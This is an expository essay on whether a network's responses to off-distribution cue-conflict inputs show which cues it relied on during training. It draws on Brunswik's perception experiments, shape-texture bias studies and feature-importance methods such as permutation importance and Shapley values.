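# Whether off-distribution conflict inputs reveal what a network relied on during training

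## Background: cues that always agree in training and tests that set them against each other

A conflict test is an experiment for finding out which of two properties of its input a neural network uses when either would work equally well. For example, researchers train an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into classes, only on red squares labelled A and blue circles labelled B. After the trained network labels new red squares and blue circles without error, the researchers show it a red circle. An output of A matches the colour, and an output of B matches the shape. Researchers disagree about whether the result shows that the network was using the matching property all along.

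Colour and shape are *cues*, which are properties of the input that can be used to predict the correct answer. The training examples are drawn from the *training distribution*, which specifies the possible inputs and how often each occurs. A red square is an *agreeing input* because both cues point to label A, while a red circle is a *conflict input* because its cues point to different labels. The red circle is also an *off-distribution input*, meaning that the training distribution would never or almost never produce it.

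An input can be off-distribution without containing a conflict. A green triangle is off-distribution for this network, but neither of its properties points to A or B, so there is nothing to conflict. A conflict input may also be in-distribution if the training data contain exceptions. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) uses training pictures that each have an object and a texture, and the experimenter sets the probability p that the two match. At p = 0.95, one training picture in twenty is a conflict input. The red squares and blue circles are the case p = 1, where conflict inputs appear only after training.

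Training usually starts from random weights and runs through the examples in random order, and a number called the *seed* fixes these choices. Two runs with the same architecture and data but different seeds produce different networks. Both may classify every red square and blue circle correctly but classify the red circle differently.

### The grid of colour and shape

The whole arrangement fits in a table with colours down the side and shapes along the top.

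| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | A (in training) | never in training |
| **Blue** | never in training | B (in training) |

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes the conflict test for L colours and L shapes, where L can be any number. X<sub>ij</sub> is a picture with colour i and shape j. The task is to recognise colour if the label of X<sub>ij</sub> is i, and shape if the label is j. A diagonal training set contains only pictures with i = j, for which the two tasks have the same labels, so the data don't show which task was intended. The conflict test uses the combinations missing from training, where i ≠ j. The design was modelled on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which clinicians use to assess how flexibly a patient can switch between rules for sorting cards.

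Scimeca and colleagues run a network on every cell and score its answers against the colour labels and, separately, against the shape labels. The two sets of labels agree only on the diagonal, so no network can score 100% on both. A network that always follows colour scores 100% on the colour labels and 1/L on the shape labels, which is 50% in the small grid above and 33% with three colours and three shapes.

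The red circle alone does not identify the rule, though. A network that outputs A for it may be following colour, or it may output A for anything that is red *or* square, and only its output for the blue square distinguishes these rules. With two empty cells and two possible labels, there are four ways to complete the grid, and only two of them follow a single cue. Training fills a smaller share of larger grids. With three cues of three values each (Scimeca and colleagues use colour, shape and size as an illustration), it fills three of 27 cells.

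*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), calls a learning task *underspecified* when several features each make it possible to reach 100% accuracy on the training set. The definition assumes the network has enough capacity to learn any of the cues, however intricate the boundary between its classes. If the network learns a cue other than the intended one, the textbook calls this misspecification. Which cue is intended depends on what people want the network to do. With a training set of red squares and blue circles, colour is the wrong cue if they want to sort by shape, but the right one if they want to sort by colour. Perfect training accuracy doesn't show how the network will classify red circles and blue squares, which are missing from the training set.

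The textbook also separates two ways in which new inputs can differ from training inputs. They may have features that never occurred in training, such as a new colour, or they may combine familiar features in a new way. Mucsányi and colleagues treat new combinations as the easier problem. The red circle is a new combination, because red and circles were both common in training but never appeared together.

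Researchers now apply the design beyond toy pictures. In the best-known version, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019, each image has the shape of one kind of object and the texture of another. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) describes it as the de facto benchmark for measuring a vision model's bias toward shape or texture. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) applies the test within a prompt. A model that handles both text and images gets two example objects with their names, which serve as the training set, and has to name a new object.

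### Brunswik on tied variables

Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with human observers much earlier. The fullest early analysis is Egon Brunswik's *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956). Brunswik objected to how his colleagues chose what to show their subjects. He distinguished between experimenters tying, interlocking and untying two variables that would otherwise be loosely correlated.

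Brunswik's example of *artificial tying* is the Galton bar, a nineteenth-century apparatus. An observer judges whether the two halves of a horizontal bar are equally long. Both halves are the same distance from the eye, so the physically longer half also casts the longer image on the retina. In his worked example, the observer sits two metres away, one half stays at 200 mm, and the other varies around that length. Across all presentations, the correlation between physical length and retinal length is exactly 1.

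Observers do very well at this task, but they could be judging the length of the object, the length of the image, or some mixture. Brunswik's point is that these possibilities have become "indistinguishable". More observers or finer measurements would not help, because every hypothesis predicts the same response on every trial. According to Brunswik, the classical experimenters were varying several things together and naming the result after one of them, although they believed they were varying only that one and holding the rest constant. The red squares have the same defect, because "the network recognises squares" and "the network recognises red" describe the network's training performance equally well.

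*Artificial interlocking* breaks the tie by setting the variables against each other. Put an 80 mm object two metres away and an adjustable one at eight metres, and ask the observer to make them equal. Someone who matches physical size will set the far object to 80 mm. Someone who matches retinal images will set it to 320 mm, since it is four times as far away. Brunswik scored the outcome with a ratio

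c = (P − r) / (P − B),

where r is the observer's setting, B the setting that is equal in physical (Brunswik said "bodily") size and P the setting that is equal in retinal size. The ratio is 1 for an observer who goes entirely by the object and 0 for one who goes entirely by the image.

Brunswik called this a "crucial experiment", meaning one that decides between rival accounts. Philosophers had long argued over whether people see the outside world or their own retinas, and here the two answers predicted different settings. Brunswik nonetheless held that the result depended on the particular sizes, distances and other conditions, which the experimenter had chosen more or less arbitrarily.

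The measurements Brunswik reports support his view. In 1933 Holaday had ten observers judge cubes on the floor of a large hall. When they judged in an ordinary, practical frame of mind, the ratio ranged from .71 to .95 depending on how far away the cubes stood. Averaged over four arrangements it was .86, and it fell to .39 when the same people tried to judge the cubes as they would appear in a perspective drawing. The experiment therefore showed that physical size can dominate, but it did not yield one number for how much physical size counts in human vision. Brunswik thought that experiments of this kind generalised worst when used to estimate the relative weight of competing factors. They do securely establish that something happens "at least under certain conditions".

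*Artificial untying* removes the correlation. One way is to hold a variable constant, as Brunswik did when he had soldiers pose in identical clothing so that dress could not influence judgments of their character. Another is the factorial design, which combines every level of each variable with every level of the others, equally often. Brunswik cites a study of rats pulling strings in which five variables at three levels each made 243 conditions, with one rat in each. On the colour and shape grid, untying means filling all the cells evenly.

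Brunswik objected that this destroys whatever relation the variables have in the subject's real surroundings. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, add that a factorial design may produce combinations that could not exist in the real world. They quote his remark that an experimenter can hardly tell whether an experiment is a normal case or "more like a bearded lady at the fringes of reality".

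Brunswik's alternative, *representative design*, was to sample situations from the subject's own environment, leave the correlations as they were, and separate the variables statistically afterwards. He tried it on one university student. Over four weeks, as Dhami and colleagues recount, an assistant stopped her at random moments, had her estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured the object and its distance. Brunswik analysed 93 of these situations, with sizes spanning a range of about 1 to 100,000. Her estimates correlated at about .99 with physical size, and still at .98 after he removed the influence of retinal size by partial correlation.

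That last step worked because physical and retinal size do not always go together in ordinary life. Their correlation was .70 in the sample, and only .14 among objects larger than ten centimetres. The student had seen small things up close and large things far away all her life. For her, as for Holaday's observers, a laboratory conflict between physical and retinal size was an unusual case of something familiar.

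The classifier has no such history. Its environment, if it has one, is the training distribution, and a representative sample of that contains only red squares and blue circles. Brunswik's remedy would therefore give the experimenter only inputs where color and shape agree, and by his own argument nobody can tell the cues apart on those. To separate them, the experimenter needs inputs where color and shape conflict, but these lie outside the training distribution. So the experimenter can't address both of Brunswik's concerns at once.

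### Three questions behind one test

Suppose the network labels the red circle A and the blue square B, the labels that match their colours. We might want to learn at least three things from this result.

Running this network on conflict inputs shows that it follows colour, at least on the inputs in the test.

The question about the training inputs is which properties of the red squares and blue circles the network's correct answers depended on. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, insist on separating this from the question about conflict inputs. They call the cue that wins when cues disagree the model's *cue preference*, and the degree to which successful recognition of ordinary images depends on a cue its *feature reliance*.

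A network can follow one cue on every conflict input even though both cues contributed to its training answers. For example, a network might add 3 points for red and 2 for square, subtract 3 for blue and 2 for circle, and output A whenever the total is positive. A red circle scores 1 and a blue square scores −1, so the network follows colour on both conflict inputs. A red square scores 5, and 2 of those points come from its shape. If colour contributed nothing, the network would still output A for a square. The conflict test correctly identifies colour as the stronger cue, but it doesn't show that shape contributed to every training answer or that shape alone would have been enough.

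A single network is weak evidence of which cue networks generally learn to follow when trained on red squares and blue circles. If six random seeds out of ten produced networks that follow colour and four produced networks that follow shape, each network would have a definite behaviour, but it would be odd to conclude that training on this data makes networks follow colour. Scimeca and colleagues repeated their experiments ten times with different random starting weights, which at least makes it possible to check for such a split.

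Much of the disagreement over conflict tests is about how far a network's response to conflict inputs shows which cue it relied on during training. One view is that the response reveals this reliance, which was hidden while the cues agreed. A second view is that the response is *extrapolation*, the network's output in a region where it had no training data, and that it shows how the network behaves there but not what produced its answers in training. A third view is that reliance can be measured, but only close to the training data, for instance by weakening one cue without setting another against it.

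## The view that conflict responses reveal what the network relied on

On this view, a network that labels the red circle "A" was already relying on colour when it labelled the red squares. Most of the method's reputation comes from one experiment with photographs.

### The cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (preprint 2018, conference paper 2019), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues studied how convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters, recognise objects. The common account was that these networks assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, but some scattered findings suggested that they rely on texture, such as fur or skin. Ordinary photographs could not settle the question because the networks had trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in which a cat nearly always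 has both the outline and the fur of a cat.

Geirhos and colleagues first tested networks on images with some cues removed. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was wider still on line drawings. This could reflect dependence on texture, but it could also reflect the fact that the networks had never been trained on line drawings, since CNNs tend to do badly on unfamiliar kinds of image. The researchers therefore turned to what is now the best-known conflict test, because they thought its images kept the statistics of natural photographs and so stayed closer to the training data.

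The source images were 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck, and 48 photographs of textures, three per category. An animal's texture was a patch of its skin or fur, and the texture for "bottle" was a picture of many bottles side by side. The set included only images that all four test networks classified correctly.

The researchers used *style transfer* to combine a shape with a texture. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the pixels of a new image until it meets two conditions, both measured inside a neural network. The network's responses to the new image must resemble its responses to the object photograph, which preserves the layout of the contours. The correlations between the network's filters must resemble those for the texture photograph, which reproduces the surface pattern without fixing where each piece of it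 goes. The researchers made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of categories, or 1,280 in all. The analysis excludes the 80 images that pair a category with itself, such as a bicycle shape with a bicycle texture.

Each network chose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the researchers mapped its choice onto the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat". Ten people saw the same images for a fifth of a second each and clicked on a category, with instructions that mentioned neither shape nor texture. If n<sub>s</sub> answers match the shape and n<sub>t</sub> match the texture, then

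shape share = n<sub>s</sub> / (n<sub>s</sub> + n<sub>t</sub>).

Answers that match neither drop out. (The literature calls this number "shape bias".)

| | Shape share | Texture share |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

In the paper's opening example, ResNet-50 gives an ordinary photograph of a cat a 71.1% probability of being a tabby. When the cat's texture is replaced with elephant skin, the network gives the image a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant. The researchers told ten further human observers to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, but their answers still leaned substantially towards shape.

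Geirhos and colleagues state the view in passing when they describe the task. They write that participants and networks have to classify the images by the features "that they most rely on".

These figures come from four networks that date from 2012 to 2015, and later systems behave differently. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) ran the test on vision-language models, which take images and text together, and found signs that they favour shape by default. Prompting them for the texture shifts their answers somewhat. Researchers still use the method, however. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) tests vision-language models on seven different cue conflicts, and *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) uses a shape-texture conflict to check what a new training method changed.

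The texture result does not depend on style transfer alone. *3DB* (2021) combined eight 3D object models with seven animal skins in near-photorealistic renderings. On images that the network had previously classified correctly, accuracy fell by 90 to 95% when the texture was changed. Later critics have found substantial problems with the original images, but the reasoning behind the test doesn't depend on those images, and four arguments support that reasoning.

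### A trained network is a fixed function

The weights stop changing when training ends, so the network labels the red circle with the same weights it used to label the red squares. If ResNet-50 labels the cat with elephant skin an elephant, whatever in it responds to elephant skin was already there when it classified ordinary photographs. Its output for this hybrid image is as much a fact about the network as its accuracy on ImageNet.

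This is correct, and it answers the objection that a conflict response is not the network's own. But a function has a value at every possible input, and its value at one input need not show how it computes its value at another.

A hypothetical network first checks for an outline and scores +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. If there is an outline, it adds 2 for a red filling or subtracts 2 for a blue one. It outputs A when the total is positive. A red circle scores +1 and a blue square −1, so colour determines the output in both conflicts. But a grey square scores +1 and a grey circle −1, so the network can do the whole task without colour. A red smear with no outline scores 0, so the network cannot do the task without shape, even though colour overrides it in conflicts.

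Real networks provide some evidence of this gap. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained simple classifiers to identify the shape or the texture of conflict images from the internal activity of a version of AlexNet with a shape share of only 37.5%. Using the convolutional layers, the classifiers identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time. A defender can fairly reply that a network may contain information that doesn't affect its answers, and Hermann and colleagues found that AlexNet's later layers lose some of it. Still, the network's answers on conflict images gave little indication of how much shape information it had extracted.

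The argument would also support conflicting conclusions about the same network. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports shape shares from 21.4% to 89.1% for a single ResNet-50, depending on whether the experimenters masked the background of the conflict images and how far they shrank the objects. The network is the same fixed function in every case, but that doesn't tell us which of these shares, if any, describes what it does with an ordinary photograph of a cat.

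### Agreeing inputs cannot separate the cues

Brunswik's Galton bar showed why adding more inputs on which the cues agree can't help tell which cue is being used. Supporters of conflict tests also argue that only inputs on which the cues disagree can distinguish a colour rule from a shape rule.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-layer network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between location and class, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had been using location. Geirhos and colleagues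 conclude that "it is impossible to distinguish between these" rules using test data like the training data, and they list conflict images among the promising ways to do it.

The inference is most convincing here because the failure is so complete. A network that had also learned a usable shape rule should have done better than chance once location stopped helping. But the network had never seen a star at the top left, so its failure there may show only that it did not carry the shape over to a new place. Geirhos and colleagues mention that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere, would have prevented this shortcut. Given the same training pictures, the two architectures would differ in how they handle places where they saw no examples.

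Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, turn the argument into a definition. Their artificial inputs carry two numerical cues, a and b, whose signs each indicate a class. After training they run the network on a grid of 900 probes that covers all combinations of values evenly, and compute

reliance on a = (2/n) × ( |Σ y<sub>i</sub> sign(a<sub>i</sub>)| − |Σ y<sub>i</sub> sign(b<sub>i</sub>)| ),

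where y<sub>i</sub> is the network's decision on probe i and n is the number of probes. Each sum measures how well the decisions line up with one cue. An agreeing probe adds the same amount to both sums, so only conflict probes can push the score away from zero. Reliance, on this definition, *is* behaviour under conflict. Hermann and colleagues then subtract the score of the statistically best classifier for the same data, since some use of a correlated cue is simply good inference.

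Their measure is easier to defend than the red circle example, because neither cue in their main experiments predicted the label more than 90% of the time. The training data therefore included cases where the cues disagreed, and those cases determine how the best classifier should respond to conflict. When the cues always agree, the score can still be computed, but the labels no longer determine what it should be.

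So inputs on which the cues agree can't separate them, but it is too strong to conclude that only inputs on which they disagree can. A researcher can also remove the colour from a red square and see whether the network still outputs A. This picture is off-distribution too, but nothing in it points to B. Or the researcher can look inside the network, as Hermann and Lampinen (2020) did in *What shapes feature representations?*. They trained networks on pictures in which two of three properties (shape, colour and texture) predicted the label perfectly, then tested how well a simple classifier could recover each property from the network's internal activity. One of the two predictive properties was always much easier to recover than the other. In both architectures they tried, colour was easier to recover than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The less recoverable property was sometimes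 harder to recover than it had been before training.

This result doesn't rely on the network's answer to a conflict, but it still needs some mixed pictures, such as blue squares. If every square is red and every circle is blue, a classifier that reads out shape and one that reads out colour learn the same labels, so neither can be more accurate than the other. Some departure from the training data therefore seems unavoidable, and it is still an open question which departure disturbs the network least.

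### When training favours a cue, the score moves

Perhaps the best evidence that conflict responses are informative is that researchers can change them deliberately. In the 2018 experiment, Geirhos and colleagues gave every photograph in ImageNet the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434, so that texture no longer predicted the label but the outline mostly survived.

To check that local texture was no longer enough to classify the repainted images, they trained networks that could see only small patches of an image at a time. With patches nine pixels wide, such a network had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images, but for only 10.0% of the repainted ones. They then trained a standard ResNet-50 on the repainted images, and its shape share on the conflict test rose from 22% to 81%. The training and test images were made with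 different style-transfer algorithms, so the network was not just recognising the traces of one algorithm.

Changes to training shift conflict responses in the predicted direction, which we would not expect if the responses were noise caused by unfamiliar inputs. Less drastic changes shift them too. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) raised ResNet-50's shape share from 19.5% to 62.2% by adding colour distortion, blur and noise, cropping more gently and training for longer, without using paintings.

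Conflict responses also vary by degree. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* describes an experiment on small photographs overlaid with a texture. The experimenters froze several pretrained image encoders and trained only a simple classifier on top, varying the match probability p. The table gives averages over seven kinds of image representation.

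| Match probability p | Texture answers on conflict images | Accuracy with the texture removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.9% | 65.9% |
| 0.75 | 29.3% | 62.7% |
| 1.00 | 85.5% | 35.6% |

The last column comes from a suppression test, which involves no conflict, and shows a change in the same direction as the conflict test. Hermann and colleagues found a similar match in the 2023 paper, using pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds. When bird and background conflicted, networks trained on small birds tended to follow the background, while those trained on large birds followed the bird more. Attribution maps, which estimate which pixels influenced an answer, showed the same shift from background to bird.

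All this makes it hard to maintain that the conflict test measures nothing, but the evidence validates less than it seems to. In the clearest of these cases, the training data made one cue more useful than the other. A network trained on the repainted ImageNet was trained on over a million outlines filled with irrelevant texture, so a cat in elephant skin resembles its training images, whereas that kind of image is new to the ordinary ResNet-50. The control establishes that a network that had to learn shape will get a high shape share, but not that a low share, in a network whose training left both cues available, comes from ignoring shape in training.

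*Early Cue Precision* pretrained two small networks, one convolutional and one attention-based, on handwritten digits whose texture always matched the label (p = 1). After a brief further round of training, the convolutional network gave the texture answer on 90.1% of conflict images and the attention-based network on 40.1%. Texture was perfectly reliable for both networks during pretraining, so its reliability can't explain the difference.

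There is also some evidence that the usual score misses differences produced by training. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* compares 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in how they were trained. The original conflict images showed a shift towards shape after training with distorted textures, but no significant shift for networks whose training explicitly rewarded shape. They also showed a large shift after adversarial training, which makes a network more resistant to tiny malicious changes to its input and which the researchers expected to leave the balance between shape and texture unchanged. I would not rely on the missing shift, because it is based on only three networks, but the unexpected one is harder to dismiss.

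### A forced choice gives a sign, not a size

A conflict test shows which cue has the larger weight but not how much larger it is, so a texture share of 78% does not mean that texture has 78% of the weight in the network's decisions. The network that gave 3 points for colour and 2 for shape followed colour on every conflict input, and it would have done the same with a narrower lead. If both cues are equally strong in every image, weights of 51 for texture and 49 for shape produce a texture share of 100%, and so do weights of 100 and 0.

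Real shares fall between 0 and 100% because the strength of the cues varies from image to image, but they still don't measure the weights the network gives the cues. Suppose that, for the 51-to-49 network, texture's lead over shape is normally distributed across images with a mean of two points. If the standard deviation is one point, the network classifies about 98% of the images by texture. If it is 20 points, the same network classifies about 54% by texture, because the test images are more varied.

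The share also doesn't show how often the model matched either cue. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* points out that a model that identifies 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape share as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The baseline ResNet-50 in the 2019 study matched the shape on 11.7% of images and the texture on 48.4%, which gives the share of 19.5%. The formula ignores the remaining 39.9% of its answers, which matched neither. With the full set of changes to training, shape matches rose to 38.3% and texture matches fell to 23.3%. The higher share in this case does reflect better recognition of shape, but confirming that requires the separate percentages.

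In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) draw the general conclusion that a network may prefer a cue in conflict images because it is salient there, and may still depend heavily on another cue that it doesn't follow in those images.

### Conflicts happen in use

The last argument is that conflict inputs also occur outside the laboratory, so anyone who deploys a network needs to know how it responds to them, even if those responses reveal nothing about training. A hairless cat has wrinkled skin rather like an elephant's, as Hermann and colleagues note. Geirhos and colleagues cite classifiers that recognised cows on grass but failed on cows at the beach. They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example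 from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there.

I find this the hardest of the four to resist, and it gives good reason to run conflict tests. But it supports only predictions about how the network will behave, not claims about what it relied on. If red circles will turn up in use, it helps to know that the network labels them A, and the reason hardly matters. The predictions also hold only for conflicts like the ones in the test. A shape share measured on style-transfer images may be a poor guide to ordinary photographs with unusual backgrounds, such as a cow on a beach, since experimenters could move the share for one ResNet-50 by almost 70 points by editing the pictures.

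With the X-rays, the two purposes need different evidence. A new hospital deciding whether to buy the system can measure the error rate on its own scans. A developer can't use failures at other hospitals to determine whether the correct diagnoses at the original hospitals were based on the lungs or the token, because a network that used both would also get worse when one of them stopped helping.

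## The view that conflict responses are extrapolation

On the second view, a network's output for a red circle is extrapolation and may have little to do with how the network labelled red squares. The most developed arguments for this come from research on how to measure *feature importance*, meaning how much each part of an input contributes to a model's prediction. Much of that work uses tables of numbers, where researchers can write the true rule themselves and check a method against it.

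### Shuffling one of two correlated columns

A common measure, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, is *permutation importance*. A researcher takes a table with one row per case and one column per feature, and measures a trained model's average error on it. The researcher then shuffles a single column, so that each row gets its value for that feature from some other row, and measures the error again:

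importance of feature j = (average error with column j shuffled) − (average error on the original rows).

If the model ignores the column, shuffling it changes nothing and the importance is zero.

Shuffling one of two related columns produces rows that could not exist. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The model still has to make predictions for these rows. The statisticians Hooker, Mentch and Zhou argued in 2021 that the importance score then depends on how the model extrapolates, and designed a simulation to show it.

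Each row has ten features, which range evenly from 0 to 1, and the outcome is

Y = X<sub>1</sub> + X<sub>2</sub> + X<sub>3</sub> + X<sub>4</sub> + X<sub>5</sub> + 0·X<sub>6</sub> + 0.5·X<sub>7</sub> + 0.8·X<sub>8</sub> + 1.2·X<sub>9</sub> + 1.5·X<sub>10</sub> + noise.

All ten features are independent in one version of the data, while X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> have a correlation of 0.9 in the other, with the same formula. The researchers trained a linear model, a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees) and a neural network on 2,000 rows of data. Based on the coefficients, X<sub>10</sub> should rank first and X<sub>6</sub> last, with X<sub>1</sub> to X<sub>5</sub> tied.

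When two roughly uniform features between 0 and 1 have a correlation of 0.9, fewer than one row in 100,000 has one feature below 0.2 and the other above 0.8. A table of 2,000 rows will almost certainly contain no such rows, but after a shuffle it will contain about 160.

With independent features, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly. When X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> were correlated, the linear model kept the right ranking, but the forest and the network overrated the pair. Borgonovo and colleagues reran the simulation, averaging over 50 repetitions, and found that only the forest overrated X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. Their network gave the two features about the same scores as when the features were independent.

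### Why the straight line got it right

The linear model succeeds because each feature's importance depends only on its coefficient and variance, not on the correlation between X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. Shuffling feature j replaces its value x with a value x′ from a random row, which changes the prediction by β(x′ − x), where β is the feature's coefficient. The importance is the average squared change, which equals 2β² times the feature's variance. A feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, so its importance is β²/6, or 0.167 for a coefficient of 1 and 0.375 for a coefficient of 1.5.

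But the linear model had no data in the empty corners either. It also extrapolated there, by extending the same flat surface, and the true rule happened to be a flat surface. Its *inductive bias*, meaning whatever in a learner's design favours one function over another when both fit the data, matched the way the researchers had generated the data. The network in the repeat seems to have succeeded for a similar reason. Its squared error was about 0.01, compared with 0.12 for the forest. An error of 0.01 was no larger than the variance of the noise, so the network had recovered the formula almost exactly where there was data, and it evidently extended the formula into the corners.

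So calling the response to the red circle extrapolation is not a sufficient objection. An extrapolated response can still be a correct guide to what the model does with ordinary inputs, if the model keeps doing the same thing. We can't tell from the score alone whether it did. The researchers could check this in the simulation because they had written the formula themselves, but nobody has such a formula for ResNet-50.

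The right score is also debatable. Borgonovo and colleagues want importance to measure what a feature contributes beyond the other features. By that standard, the correct value for X<sub>1</sub> falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises to 0.9, because X<sub>2</sub> supplies most of the same information. The linear model's score is then also wrong.

### What a random forest does in an empty corner

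A decision tree cuts the space of inputs into rectangles, one threshold at a time, and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in each rectangle. Every rectangle must therefore contain some training data, including those that extend into corners of the space where there is none.

In a simpler case, two features have a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome is X<sub>1</sub> plus a little noise. The training rows lie along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Shuffling X<sub>2</sub> might turn the row (0.1, 0.1) into (0.1, 0.9), in the empty top-left corner, but the right prediction is still 0.1 because X<sub>2</sub> has no effect on the outcome.

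The rectangle that covers that corner in a given tree may be tall and narrow, extending down to the data near (0.1, 0.1), so that the tree predicts about 0.1. Or it may be low and wide, extending across to the data near (0.9, 0.9), so that the tree predicts about 0.9. Wide rectangles come from cuts on X<sub>2</sub>, which are common in the forest because X<sub>2</sub> predicts the outcome almost as well as X<sub>1</sub> does along the diagonal. If six trees in ten have the tall rectangle and four have the wide one, the forest predicts about 0.42. Shuffling an irrelevant feature has then moved the prediction from 0.1 to 0.42, so the feature looks important.

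In the ten-feature simulation, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> both matter, and an additional effect raises both their scores. Because they increase together along the diagonal, the outcome rises twice as fast there as it does along X<sub>3</sub>. A cut on either one therefore removes more error than a cut on X<sub>3</sub>, although all three have the same coefficient, so the trees cut on X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> more often.

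In neural networks, which don't divide the input space into rectangles, the problem is mostly variance. Networks trained on the same correlated data make very similar predictions along the diagonal but diverge in the corners. A network with erratic predictions in a corner will have large errors on rows shuffled into it, whichever feature the researcher shuffled.

The forest does seem to have relied on X<sub>2</sub> in the simpler case, since it made cuts on X<sub>2</sub> during training. This complicates the use of the simulation against conflict tests. The forest's score for X<sub>2</sub> is a poor guide to the world, where X<sub>2</sub> has no effect, but it is less clearly wrong as a guide to the forest. It does overstate the size of the reliance, because a prediction can move by 0.3 in an empty corner even though the cuts on X<sub>2</sub> made hardly any difference along the diagonal.

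### House prices of minus a million dollars

The failures can be much larger on real data. Borgonovo and colleagues trained several models on the Boston Housing data, 506 census records from the 1970s with 13 features, to predict house values in thousands of dollars. A linear regression that included products of pairs of features was the most accurate. Shuffling one column, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised its error by about 220. Guessing the average value for every house would have given a squared error of about 84. When the researchers restricted the shuffle so that the new rows stayed close to real ones, the increase fell to 0.72.

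They also computed *Shapley values*, which divide a single prediction among the features. The method reveals a case's features one by one, fills in the rest with values from other cases, and averages each feature's effect on the prediction over all possible orders. For one house, worth $8,800 and predicted at $6,000, the property-tax rate received a Shapley value of $448,000. The calculation had combined feature values from different houses, and the regression predicted a price of minus $1 million for one of these composites.

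The random forest was the least affected model on this data, though it had been the worst in the simulation. How a model extrapolates therefore depends on the data as well as its design, so a researcher can't avoid the problem by picking a kind of model that extrapolates well.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) measures how often such splices produce wrong explanations. It tests an outlier detector on synthetic data, so the correct explanation of each case is known. A quarter of the explanations based on splices were wrong when the data had minimal noise, rising to two-thirds with more noise. Explanations based only on realistic combinations were wrong far less often at every noise level. The splicing had created new outliers, and the explanations based on splices reflected the model's response to them.

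### The argument from expectations

The usual objection to these tests is that their inputs are unfamiliar to the model. If a model's accuracy drops after a researcher deletes words from a sentence, the cause might be the missing information or the strangeness of the altered sentence. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) share this worry but reject this way of stating it.

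They argue that the cause is unambiguous for a single trained network, since the researcher replaced some words and the output changed. The output might have been different if mutilated sentences had been familiar, but a network familiar with them would have had different training data and so would be "a different model". Its behaviour can't show that the first network's response wasn't genuine. Supporters of conflict tests make much the same point when they say that a trained network is a fixed function.

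Hase and colleagues therefore base their objection on what people take an explanation to mean. People who hear that a word was "important" to a decision expect this to reflect how the network learned to treat the word as evidence. If the importance score also reflects the random starting weights, or a design choice that nobody meant to explain, it conveys different information from what people expect. Hase and colleagues call such an explanation *socially misaligned*, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

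Their example is a network that classifies single words as positive or negative. The researcher starts with BERT, a language model, and trains it on a dictionary of words with sentiment labels. To find out how important a word was, the researcher replaces it with the *mask token*, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word, and sees how far the network's confidence falls. Each input is one word long, so every replacement produces the same input, a lone mask token. The importance of any word is then

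(confidence in the predicted class given the word) − (confidence in that class given the mask token).

The dictionary contains no entry for the mask token, so no training label specified the network's output for it. Suppose two networks trained with different seeds both give "wonderful" a 95% probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 90% and the other gives it 20%. The word then has an importance of 5 points in the first network and 75 in the second, although both learned the same thing about it from the same dictionary.

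(BERT had met the mask token in its earlier training, where it learned to guess hidden words. But that training attached no sentiment to it.)

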